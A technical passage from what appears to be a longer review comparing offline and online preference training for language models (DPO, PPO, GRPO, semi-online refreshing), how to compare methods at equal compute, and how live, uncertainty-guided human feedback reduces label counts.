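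Iterative DPO also trained on the model's own responses, so fresh samples alone cannot explain PPO's lead. PPO's success depended on careful tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, the supervised model scored 38.6% and standard PPO scored 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% after three changes, including much larger batches.

Ivison and colleagues found a smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered more than the method. DPO on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, while PPO on the other four datasets never exceeded 58.7. A developer with one of those four could therefore gain more by downloading UltraFeedback than by doing the sampling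 that PPO requires. Someone already using UltraFeedback could gain 1.2 points with PPO.

PPO and DPO differ in their loss and their use of a reward model as well as in sampling, so neither study isolates the effect of fresh responses. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) came closer with a small comparison in *D2PO*. They trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on four artificial tasks, starting from 50,000 preferences each time. On one task, using as many different nouns as possible in 50 tokens, ordinary DPO scored 12 and PPO scored 24.9. DPO's loss applied to fresh responses, labelled by a frozen reward model, scored 33.2. This combination beat ordinary DPO on all four tasks, while PPO did so on only two, so the improvement came from the fresh responses and did not require PPO's way of updating the policy.

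### The same loss with stored or fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran this kind of comparison in much more detail. Throughout, they used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that moves the gap between the two responses' log-ratios toward a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The offline version trained on stored pairs. The online version trained on pairs the current policy had just written, labelled by a preference model fitted to the same stored pairs. A separate model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of human raters, labelled the stored data and judged the final policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

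To compare the two fairly, Tang and colleagues looked at policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\,\vert\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,\vert\,x)}\right]$$

E is the average over responses y that the policy π_θ generates, and π_ref is the model before alignment. If π_ref gives two responses equal probability and π_θ gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

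Tang and colleagues treat KL divergence as a budget because alignment tends to go wrong when the policy moves too far. In their runs, quality rose with the divergence and then fell, as the policy began to exploit errors in the preference model or in its limited data. Online training generally gave better policies than offline training at the same divergence, and the best online policies were better than the best offline ones on all four datasets.

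This result does not settle which approach is more efficient, because KL divergence does not measure compute. A higher learning rate can move a policy the same distance in fewer updates, and the formula omits the compute used to generate responses. Tang and colleagues say they did not prioritize computational efficiency and that online methods tend to need more compute. By the counting rules given earlier, each online update in this setup takes about 12N operations per token, compared with 8N offline.

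The experiments suggest that longer training cannot replace fresh responses. The online runs lasted 4,000 updates. Some offline runs lasted 20,000 and so used about three times as many operations, but the best offline results were still worse than the online ones.

They then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
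| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy at this with its win rate | Little correlation |
| Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline | Only imitate the better response in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
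| The policies are too small | Increase them from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The first test is the most informative. Training the same model on the saved data in its original order would reproduce the online run exactly. Shuffling keeps every pair but breaks the match between a response and the version of the policy that learns from it. Heavier shuffling made the results much worse, so this match seems to account for much of the benefit of online training. The match can be approximate, since light shuffling did no harm.

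Tang and colleagues did not rule out coverage completely. When the policy only imitated the better response, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. As the policies grew, training on the shuffled data also came closer to online results on two of three datasets. But producing this data requires doing the online run first. A more usable finding is that offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or something close to it.

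### Refreshing the generating model less often

If light shuffling is harmless, the generating model may not need new parameters after every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started each run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared offline, semi-online and fully online training by varying s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model.

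They trained on two kinds of task:

- In maths, the model answered competition problems from the NuminaMath dataset, and a program checked the final answers. DPO used a random correct response and a random incorrect one for each problem. Each update used 64 problems.
- In instruction-following, the model answered 1,000 real user prompts, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses. DPO used the best and the worst. Training lasted 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each.

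The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by a 2023 version of GPT-4. All figures are percentages with standard errors.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 ± 1.6 | 27.3 ± 1.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 ± 1.6 | 53.2 ± 1.5 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 ± 1.2 | |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 81.6 ± 1.0 |
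| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | | 78.7 ± 1.2 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 83.1 ± 1.0 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 ± 1.3 | 75.2 ± 1.2 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of the available improvement on both tests. In maths, the other four methods were too close together to rank, so refreshing the model every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. In instruction-following, s = 10 came within 1.5 points of fully online training, a gap about the size of the uncertainty. Win rates were lower with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO still beat offline DPO by more than 20 points.

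The instruction-following result isolates the effect of freshness better than the maths result, because its three forms of DPO shared the same settings and the same fixed reference model. In maths, the runs differed in more than freshness, since the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model at each refresh and the offline run did not. These updates kept training stable; without them, responses could become extremely short. The standard errors also omit variation between repeated training runs, and all the runs started from one model.

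Training can fail if the model is refreshed too rarely. In instruction-following, Lanchantin and colleagues found training too unstable with a refresh every 100 updates (s = 100), or about three passes through the 1,000 prompts. In maths, DPO still worked at this interval with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At the same learning rate, the GRPO runs of Song and colleagues collapsed even with a refresh every 8 updates. This may be because DPO's loss does not assume that the current policy wrote the responses, but the two studies also used different models and data.

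### Parallel generation and its unmeasured savings

Semi-online training requires as much arithmetic as online training because it generates as many responses, but it allows more efficient scheduling. The generating model stays fixed for s updates, so the inference software can produce the responses for all of them together. At s = 100 in the maths task, it could work through 6,400 problems without a pause, instead of stopping after every 64. Other GPUs could meanwhile train on responses from the previous interval, although those responses would be staler.

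The earlier profiling example, in which one long response stretched a batch of 100 responses to 170 seconds, shows how much time this might save. Ten such batches, run one after another, would take 1,700 seconds. If the GPU could start a response from a later batch whenever another finished, all ten would take at most about 400 seconds.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe this advantage but report no running times, throughput or GPU-hours for any value of s. They say the speedup depends on how developers implement the parallel generation. Their length limits were 2,048 tokens in maths and 1,024 in instruction-following, so waiting for the longest response would waste less time than in the example. Their study shows that semi-online training keeps most of the quality of online training, but not how much time it saves.

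In the instruction-following experiment, the online run used each of the 1,000 prompts about 48 times and generated new responses each time. An offline run could generate responses once and reuse them. With eight responses per prompt and the model sizes in the earlier worked example, generating and scoring take two-thirds of online DPO's operations, so online DPO would need about three times as many operations as the offline run. The ratio of running times would probably be higher.

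Whether fresh responses are worth the extra computation depends on the target. Offline DPO reached 53.7% on Math500, which is enough for a developer who needs 50%, but one who needs 57% would have to refresh the responses. On AlpacaEval, fresh responses added 30 points, which could justify a threefold increase in computation for many purposes, but some of this gain may come from exploiting the reward model's preference for long answers. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online training, so Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

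### When stored responses work better

Fresh responses can also make results worse. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO, using either stored responses from UltraFeedback or fresh ones from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both, so label quality did not favour either set. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round of training.

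| Model | Before DPO | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (supervised version) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |

Fresh responses tripled the gain for Llama-3, which had already been through alignment training, but more than halved it for Zephyr. Phi-2 and Qwen became worse than before. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model learns little from comparing two of its own responses because it rarely writes a good one. They think stored responses from several stronger models give it a wider range of examples.

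Stored responses worked better for Zephyr at first, and fresh ones worked better once it had improved. A first round on stored responses and a second on fresh ones gave a win rate of 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for two rounds on stored responses and 19.2% for two rounds on fresh ones. For a model like this, sampling fresh responses in the first round adds computation and lowers quality.

Some of the apparent benefit of fresh responses may come from their quality. Sun and colleagues also gave Zephyr a second round of training on stored responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but no fresher. These raised its win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. More than half of the advantage over UltraFeedback therefore came without sampling from Zephyr. Tang and colleagues found no such benefit from better responses, but they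 used much smaller models and a different loss.

Sun and colleagues predict which source will work better by comparing fresh and stored responses to the same prompts and choosing the source the preference model favours more often. Fresh responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which matches the results in the table. The test was wrong once, for Zephyr after a first round on fresh responses. A developer could probably run it on a few hundred prompts, which would take little computation compared with generating fresh responses for a whole dataset.

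The order that worked for Zephyr does not always work. With another loss, SLiC-HF, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% after a round on stored responses to 12.7% after a further round on fresh ones. Sun and colleagues sampled fresh responses only once per round, so their results are better evidence about infrequent refreshing than about fully online training.

### Sampling only where it helps

*Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MetaAPO, which chooses between stored and fresh responses prompt by prompt during training. For each stored pair, it computes how strongly the current policy favours the preferred response, using the quantity inside the DPO loss. A very small neural network turns this into a weight w between 0 and 1. MetaAPO then generates fresh responses for the prompt with probability 1 − w, so it mostly samples where the policy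 does not yet favour the preferred response.

When it does sample, it trains on the stored pair and the fresh pair together:

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stored}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fresh}}$$

With w at 0.3, a prompt has a 70% chance of receiving fresh responses, and the fresh pair then counts for 70% of the loss. The small network keeps learning during training, so its weights reflect how much fresh responses have helped.

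Yang and colleagues report that MetaAPO beat both offline and online methods on three benchmarks while using 42% fewer fresh samples than online DPO. This suggests that standard online training generates many samples for prompts where stored data would be enough. A reward model labelled the samples, so using fewer of them reduces computation but not human work.

MetaAPO probably saves less than 42% of total computation, because it processes every stored pair to decide where to sample and trains on two pairs instead of one for each prompt it selects. If both methods generate eight responses per prompt and use a reward model as large as the policy, then by the counting rules given earlier, online DPO takes 48N operations per prompt for each token of response length, and MetaAPO takes about 45N, or 6% fewer. Running time could fall by a larger percentage, because MetaAPO does less token-by-token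 generation.

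## Comparisons at equal computing cost

Most of the experiments on fresh responses gave each method the same number of updates or rounds, so the methods used different amounts of computing. A developer with a limited budget needs to know which method gives the better model for the same cost. Researchers can test this in three ways:

- In a fixed-budget comparison, every method trains until it has used the same amount of computing, and the researchers compare quality.
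- In a fixed-target comparison, every method trains until it reaches the same quality, and they compare the cost.
- In a curve comparison, they measure quality at many points during training and plot it against the computing used so far.

### How the budget can decide the winner

In a hypothetical example, two methods train the same model, which starts with an accuracy of 20%.

| GPU-hours used | Fast starter | Slow starter |
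|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 48.2% | 52.0% |
| 4,000 | 49.5% | 57.6% |

The method that improves faster at first scores 4 points higher than the other with a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours, but 8 points lower with 4,000. The two methods score the same at about 1,400 GPU-hours.

The choice of target affects the comparison just as much. The fast starter reaches 40% after about 710 GPU-hours and the slow starter after 1,000, but to reach 48% the fast starter needs about 1,870 GPU-hours and the slow starter only 1,530. The fast starter never reaches 55%, so there is no ratio of GPU-hours to report at that target. The full curves show all of these comparisons, but they require long runs and frequent testing.

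### Speed and ceiling in ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves to reinforcement learning runs on maths problems. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and led to a training recipe called ScaleRL. They describe each run with an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid):

$$R_C = R_0 + (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

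R_C is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. The ceiling A is the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited computing. The midpoint C_mid is the computing needed for half of the total gain. The efficiency exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises. A run reaches 80% of its total gain at twice the midpoint if B is 2, and at four times the midpoint if B is 1. Both curves in the example above have a B of 2. The fast starter has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 500 GPU-hours, and the slow starter has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours.

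A method that improves faster at first does not necessarily have a higher ceiling, which is the best score it can reach with more training. A developer can make up for a slow start by training longer, but not for a low ceiling. Scores at the end of a short run therefore do not show which method has the higher ceiling, although a curve fitted to the early part of a stable run can give an estimate.

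Khatri and colleagues found that several choices, including larger batches and allowing responses of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed improvement at first but raised the level at which performance plateaued. Anyone who stopped early would have picked the smaller batches and shorter responses. Asynchronous training with frequent weight updates left the plateau about the same but reached it sooner, because the GPUs were idle less.

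The ceiling depends on the whole recipe rather than on any single algorithm. In the team's basic setup, computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but in the finished ScaleRL recipe the same change made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing DAPO's loss with one that caps importance weights also raised the ceiling in the basic setup, but in the finished recipe it mainly improved speed, raising the exponent from 1.77 to 2.01.

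The ceiling is also an extrapolation, though a fairly well tested one. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, and results over the next 50,000 followed it closely. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so differences between methods smaller than that mean little. The fits normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run, and most published comparisons of alignment methods use far less than that in total.

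### Dividing a sampling budget

A fixed budget still leaves open how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget for GRPO-style training in generated responses:

$$\text{responses}=\text{problems per update}\times\text{responses per problem}\times\text{updates}$$

If each update uses 32 problems, a fixed total of about a million responses allows 4,096 updates with 8 responses per problem, or 64 updates with 512 responses per problem. Cheng and colleagues tried many ways of dividing the total on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours.

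The best number of responses per problem rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. Training with few responses per problem improved performance quickly but reached a plateau early, while training with more kept improving it for longer. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 responses per problem worked best at the largest budgets, and using 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems, the best number levelled off earlier.

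Larger groups helped on the easier problems by making the model more reliable at what it could already solve. On the hard problems, they helped because they were more likely to contain a rare correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the chance that a group contains a correct answer is 8% for a group of 8, 47% for a group of 64 and 99% for a group of 512.

The number of problems per update mattered much less within a moderate range. Khatri and colleagues likewise saw almost no change when they varied responses per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch size fixed.

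If a study comparing online and offline methods runs GRPO with one group size at one budget, a poor GRPO result may come from the group size. Cheng and colleagues count long and short responses equally, although they report that counting tokens gives similar allocation rules.

### GPU-hours per percentage point

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compares offline and online methods in OXRL, a framework that runs them all on the same code. The comparison used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Li divided each method's GPU-hours by the percentage points it gained over the starting model. "Online RL" here means a version of GRPO with four responses per problem, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

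| Model size | Method | Gain (points) | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | DPO | 14.4 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 billion | Online RL | 12.9 | 6.1 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | 23.2 | 0.23 | 0.010 |
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 17.9 | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 billion | Online RL | 26.8 | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
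| 7 billion | DPO | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | SimPO | 10.0 | 5.5 | 0.55 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online RL gained 8.9 points more than DPO and used 8.5 times as many GPU-hours. It was the better choice for a developer who needed the highest score, since 2.8 GPU-hours cost less than ten dollars at Li's price of about $3 per hour. At 0.5 billion parameters, online RL used far more GPU-hours than DPO and gained fewer points. It also used more than twice as many GPU-hours as it did on the larger model, so something other than model size, perhaps response length, must have caused the increase.

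GPU-hours per point is a poor guide to the value of additional compute, because it averages early points, which take little compute, with later ones, which take much more. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.2 points at 0.01 GPU-hours each. Online RL gained 3.6 more, at about 0.7 GPU-hours each. The table also gives only one stopping point per method, so it compares the methods at neither a fixed budget nor a fixed target. For example, it does not show what DPO would gain from 2.8 GPU-hours of training.

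Li's GPU-hours for DPO exclude the time spent generating its preference pairs, which came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems. This omission could matter for a single run. Evaluating a model on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems took at least 5 minutes. At that speed, two attempts at every training problem would take almost an hour on one GPU, raising DPO's total from 0.33 to about 1.3 GPU-hours. Online RL would then use 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as DPO, instead of 8.5 times as many. Faster inference software would shrink this correction. So would reusing the pairs, since Li trained 20 versions of DPO five times each, and one set could serve them all.

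The results come from a single author and one family of models, and they depend heavily on whether answers must use the expected format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under strict marking, which requires that format, and 62.9% under flexible marking, which accepts any format. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO comes first under strict marking, but under flexible marking it falls to fourth of the five offline methods and DPO comes first.

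The advantage of online RL did not extend to harder problems either. When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems, all five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, and online RL and DPO were 0.08 points apart. Li did not run online RL at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether larger models would gain enough from it to justify the extra GPU-hours.

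### Counting the tuning runs

Training time accounts for only part of a team's costs. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many responses, keeps those a checker marks correct, and fine-tunes the model on them. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles such as squaring the even numbers in a range and finding the median.

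In the main comparison, rejection sampling and GRPO used the same 100 problems of mixed difficulty and 19,200 sampled responses each. Rejection sampling drew all of its responses from the starting model before training, while GRPO drew its responses from the current policy over 300 updates. The GPU-hours below cover three runs of each method.

| GPU-hours | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
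|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Other settings tried during tuning | 22.1 | none |
| Evaluation | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Published total | 31.0 | 32.0 |

GRPO used 3.9 times as much computing as the other method when only training time is counted, but about the same amount when tuning and evaluation are included. Accuracy rose from 67.3% before training to 78.8% with GRPO and 69.6% with the other method.

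The near-equal totals come from uneven tuning, though. Chaudhry tried nine settings for rejection sampling so that a GRPO win could not be attributed to poor tuning of the other method. GRPO had no such search and used a recipe from earlier work almost unchanged. Trying eight more settings at about 9 GPU-hours each would have added about 72 GPU-hours and brought its total to about 104. The totals therefore show how much computing time this study used, but not how much the two methods need when a developer tunes both.

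Rejection sampling's total also leaves out the time spent generating responses, because all of its runs shared one set, whereas GRPO's training time includes generating new responses in every run. The omitted sampling took at most about 41 GPU-hours. That figure is all the metered time outside the methods' totals, including discarded runs and other tests.

GRPO does not always take longer to train than rejection sampling. On a set of easy problems, GRPO used 15.5 GPU-hours for training and rejection sampling used 21.3. Rejection sampling had more responses to fine-tune on because more of the samples were correct, and its best setting made eight passes over them instead of four.

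Rejection sampling did somewhat better when it drew new responses from the model as it improved. On a smaller set of problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and sampling in three rounds narrowed that gap by 3.2 points. GRPO refreshed its responses 300 times, but it also learned from wrong answers, so more frequent refreshing may not explain the remaining gap.

Evaluating the GRPO models took 2.6 times as many GPU-hours, probably because these models wrote longer responses. A deployed model would need the same kind of extra computation for every query.

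### GPU-hours without idle time

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compare PPO with GRPO using estimates of idealized GPU-hours, which count only the time each part of the training system needs a GPU. The estimates exclude time when a GPU is reserved but idle, although a team still pays to rent it.

One experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete jobs by typing commands into a computer terminal. PPO with 128 trajectories per update matched the test score of GRPO with 512 and needed about a quarter of the computing (91 idealized GPU-hours versus 342). But with 2,048 trajectories per update, all the methods scored about the same, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computing than the two versions of PPO.

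This happens because PPO uses a value model, also called a critic, to reduce the random error in each update. The critic helps most when there are few trajectories to average over. With thousands of trajectories, averaging removes much of the error, and the critic's extra computation brings less benefit. The curves for PPO and GRPO therefore cross, as in the hypothetical example. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal agent only once, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.

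Idealized hours make algorithms easier to compare by removing some of the differences between training systems that distorted the comparisons of PPO software. But they can also leave out waiting that an algorithm itself causes, such as the wait for SRPO's second round of generation. If PPO's small batches kept the reserved GPUs busy half the time and GRPO's larger ones kept them busy 80% of the time, PPO would need 182 rented GPU-hours and GRPO about 428. PPO's advantage would then fall from 3.8 times to 2.3 times.

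### Equal tokens, equal time and equal updates

Even when the computing budget is strictly controlled, the result of a comparison can depend on the unit used to measure that budget. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models in a total of 1,668 runs. They preregistered each study by writing down its hypotheses and main comparisons beforehand.

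They tested a reward that gives separate credit to different parts of a solution. It cuts each response at five points and generates four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer shows how promising the solution was at that point. These continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference in accuracy from ordinary GRPO was as follows:

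| What the two methods had in common | Difference from ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

Each update was slightly better with the new reward but used far more tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the new reward made 50. Counting tokens overstates the difference in computing time, because the system generates the new reward's continuations in large batches and never trains on them. Ordinary GRPO therefore took 0.43 hours to use its tokens, while the new reward took 0.14 hours. Only the equal-token result was a preregistered main comparison, but the time result favored the same method, as did all twelve repeated runs.

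Singh and colleagues also tested a method that uses less compute. It predicts how often the model will solve each problem and trains mostly on problems the model is expected to solve about half the time. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for the same number of tokens, and it reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens.

The gain came mostly from faster progress early in training. In a study that continued to twice the token budget, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling GRPO's learning rate also produced the same improvement as choosing the problems. Without that test, the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for the baseline would have been mistaken for an advantage of the new method.

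### From checkable answers to human preferences

None of these studies trained on human preferences. Nearly all of their language-model experiments used maths, puzzles or terminal tasks, where a program can check the result. The effects of the computing budget, of which computation is counted and of unequal tuning should carry over to preference training, because they do not depend on where the reward comes from. The measured ratios and ceilings are less likely to carry over.

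Quality peaked and then fell in the experiments of Tang and colleagues because a reward model, unlike a program that checks maths answers, can become less accurate as training continues. The ScaleRL curve has no such peak, so it might fit the reward model's scores even while people's opinion of the responses was getting worse. A method that learns faster could also pass its peak sooner and lose a fixed-budget comparison that it would have won with early stopping.

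The best way to divide a sampling budget may also depend on the type of reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of responses that all fail provides no training signal for GRPO, which is one reason to use large groups on hard problems. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, so smaller groups may be enough.

PPO's advantage at small budgets might shrink in preference training, because the critics in Wei and colleagues' study had access to reference answers or the tests used for grading, and an open-ended conversation has neither. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for instruction-following and found a large gain from fresh responses, but they compared offline and online training after equal numbers of updates, not equal amounts of computation.

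## What live human feedback saves and what it costs

Fresh responses help a team make better use of the judgments it already has, and live feedback can also greatly reduce the number of judgments it needs. However, with live feedback, GPUs may sit idle while people give their judgments. Most researchers who have measured the reduction used software in place of people, so their experiments don't include this idle time.

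### Twenty thousand labels instead of two hundred thousand

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, a simulated person chose the better of two responses. They compared four procedures:

- The baseline uses predetermined feedback, with labels only on the initial model's responses.
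- The periodic version collects labels in rounds of 400 batches, using the latest policy's responses each time. After every round, it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- The online version updates the reward model and then the policy after every batch.
- The uncertainty-guided version also updates after every batch, but it chooses which two responses the person compares.

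The periodic version needs more computation as the rounds get shorter. If each of K rounds repeats the training on all earlier labels, the total is (K+1)/2 times that of a single run. With 200,000 labels and about eight rounds, this is 4.5 times as much training. The online version avoids the repetition by updating its existing models.

Asghari and colleagues measure uncertainty by attaching 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which gives its own score. These add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 pairs. For each pair, every small network predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other, and the algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

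If half the networks predict 90% and the other half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half was closer. If all of them predict 50%, the variance is zero and a label would add little, because the networks agree that the two responses are equally good. For one prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

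The simpler method of choosing pairs with similar scores doesn't make this distinction. Singhal and colleagues tried it in D2PO and found that it generally worked about as well as choosing pairs at random.

Frequent updates caused a further problem, because earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. The policy update changes the probability of a response in proportion to p − ½, where p is the estimated probability that a person would prefer it to the other response. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant ε:

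$$\text{signal} = p-\tfrac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$$

If p is 0.7 for the better response, the two signals without the constant are +0.20 and −0.20. With an illustrative ε of 0.01, they become +0.21 and −0.19, which gives the pair a slight net push upward. Adding the constant prevented the collapse, while lowering the learning rate only delayed it and gave worse results.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided version matched the win rate that predetermined feedback reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion, a thousandfold saving. For this they fit a curve to each method's results:

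$$w(n)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate against the initial model after n labels, and a and b are fitted constants. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for predetermined feedback. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 70 times. The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the projection for predetermined feedback goes 5,000 times beyond the data. The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about the shape of two curves.

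Even the tenfold saving is in simulated labels, which came from a Gemini-based reward model trained on real human judgments. The reward model sampled each choice using Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are, but its scoring stayed the same throughout. Its scores also determined the final win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would still have scored well.

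The label counts cover only the reported runs. Asghari and colleagues developed all four procedures by trial and error, which is easy when software supplies the labels. With real people, each trial of a live method needs new labels, because different settings produce different responses. Ten trials with 20,000 labels each would use 200,000, as many as the predetermined dataset contains. A developer could reuse that dataset for every trial of the method that trains on it. A team using a live method could probably collect fewer new labels by starting each trial with labels from earlier ones.

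### What the saving costs in computing

The new algorithm needs fewer labels partly because it samples many more responses per label. The policy generates 16 responses to the labelled prompt and then 16 to a new, unlabelled prompt, for a total of 32. It trains on some of the second 16 using only the reward model's scores. Training on pre-collected feedback takes about four responses per label, two for the person to compare and two more when the policy trains, assuming one pass over the prompts.

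The table below compares the two methods at the point where they reach the same win rate. The figures are calculated from the procedure that Asghari and colleagues describe, not measured. The FLOP totals use the counting rules given earlier, assume 500-token responses, and include scoring responses and updating the reward model.

| | Predetermined feedback | Uncertainty-guided live feedback |
|---|---|---|
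| Labels | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Responses generated per label | 4 | 32 |
| Responses generated in total | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Responses used to update the policy | 400,000 | 160,000 |
| FLOPs | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The live method therefore needs a tenth as many labels, but it generates only 20% fewer responses and uses about 40% fewer operations. Running time might fall by more than 40% if labels arrive instantly, because the live method generates 1,024 responses at a time in 626 stages. Policy training with predetermined feedback generates 128 at a time in 3,125 stages, and these smaller batches use a large group of GPUs less efficiently.

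Singhal and colleagues' method, D2PO, uses more sampling to reduce the number of live labels needed, at a similar rate. It collects labels on the current policy's responses and uses them to update the reward model, which then labels many more pairs for training the policy. The policy generated 32 responses per live label on three of their four artificial tasks and 64 on the fourth.

A formula, rather than people, supplied the labels on those tasks. On a task that rewards using common words from a list, D2PO needed 100 live labels to reach a score that took 300 when the policy learned only from the live labels. It showed no clear saving on simple arithmetic. Updating the reward model was essential. When Singhal and colleagues froze a reward model trained on 50,000 labels, its accuracy on the policy's newest responses fell on most tasks, at times to about 50%, no better than chance.

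### A smaller saving over a stronger baseline

The tenfold saving is so large partly because it is measured against predetermined feedback. When Zhang compared a new method, DEPO, with a version of DPO that already receives new labels in each of three rounds, the saving was much smaller.

DEPO encourages the policy toward responses that differ in ways earlier comparisons have not covered. It summarizes each response as 512 numbers taken from the model's internal activations. The difference between two responses is then a vector ψ, and the bonus for the pair is

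$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}\,,\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over all earlier comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and γ and λ are constants. Suppose there were only two numbers per response, with λ at 1, and 99 earlier pairs had all differed by one unit in the first number. A new pair that differs by one unit in that number receives a bonus of 0.1γ, and one that differs by one unit in the other number receives a bonus of γ, ten times as large.

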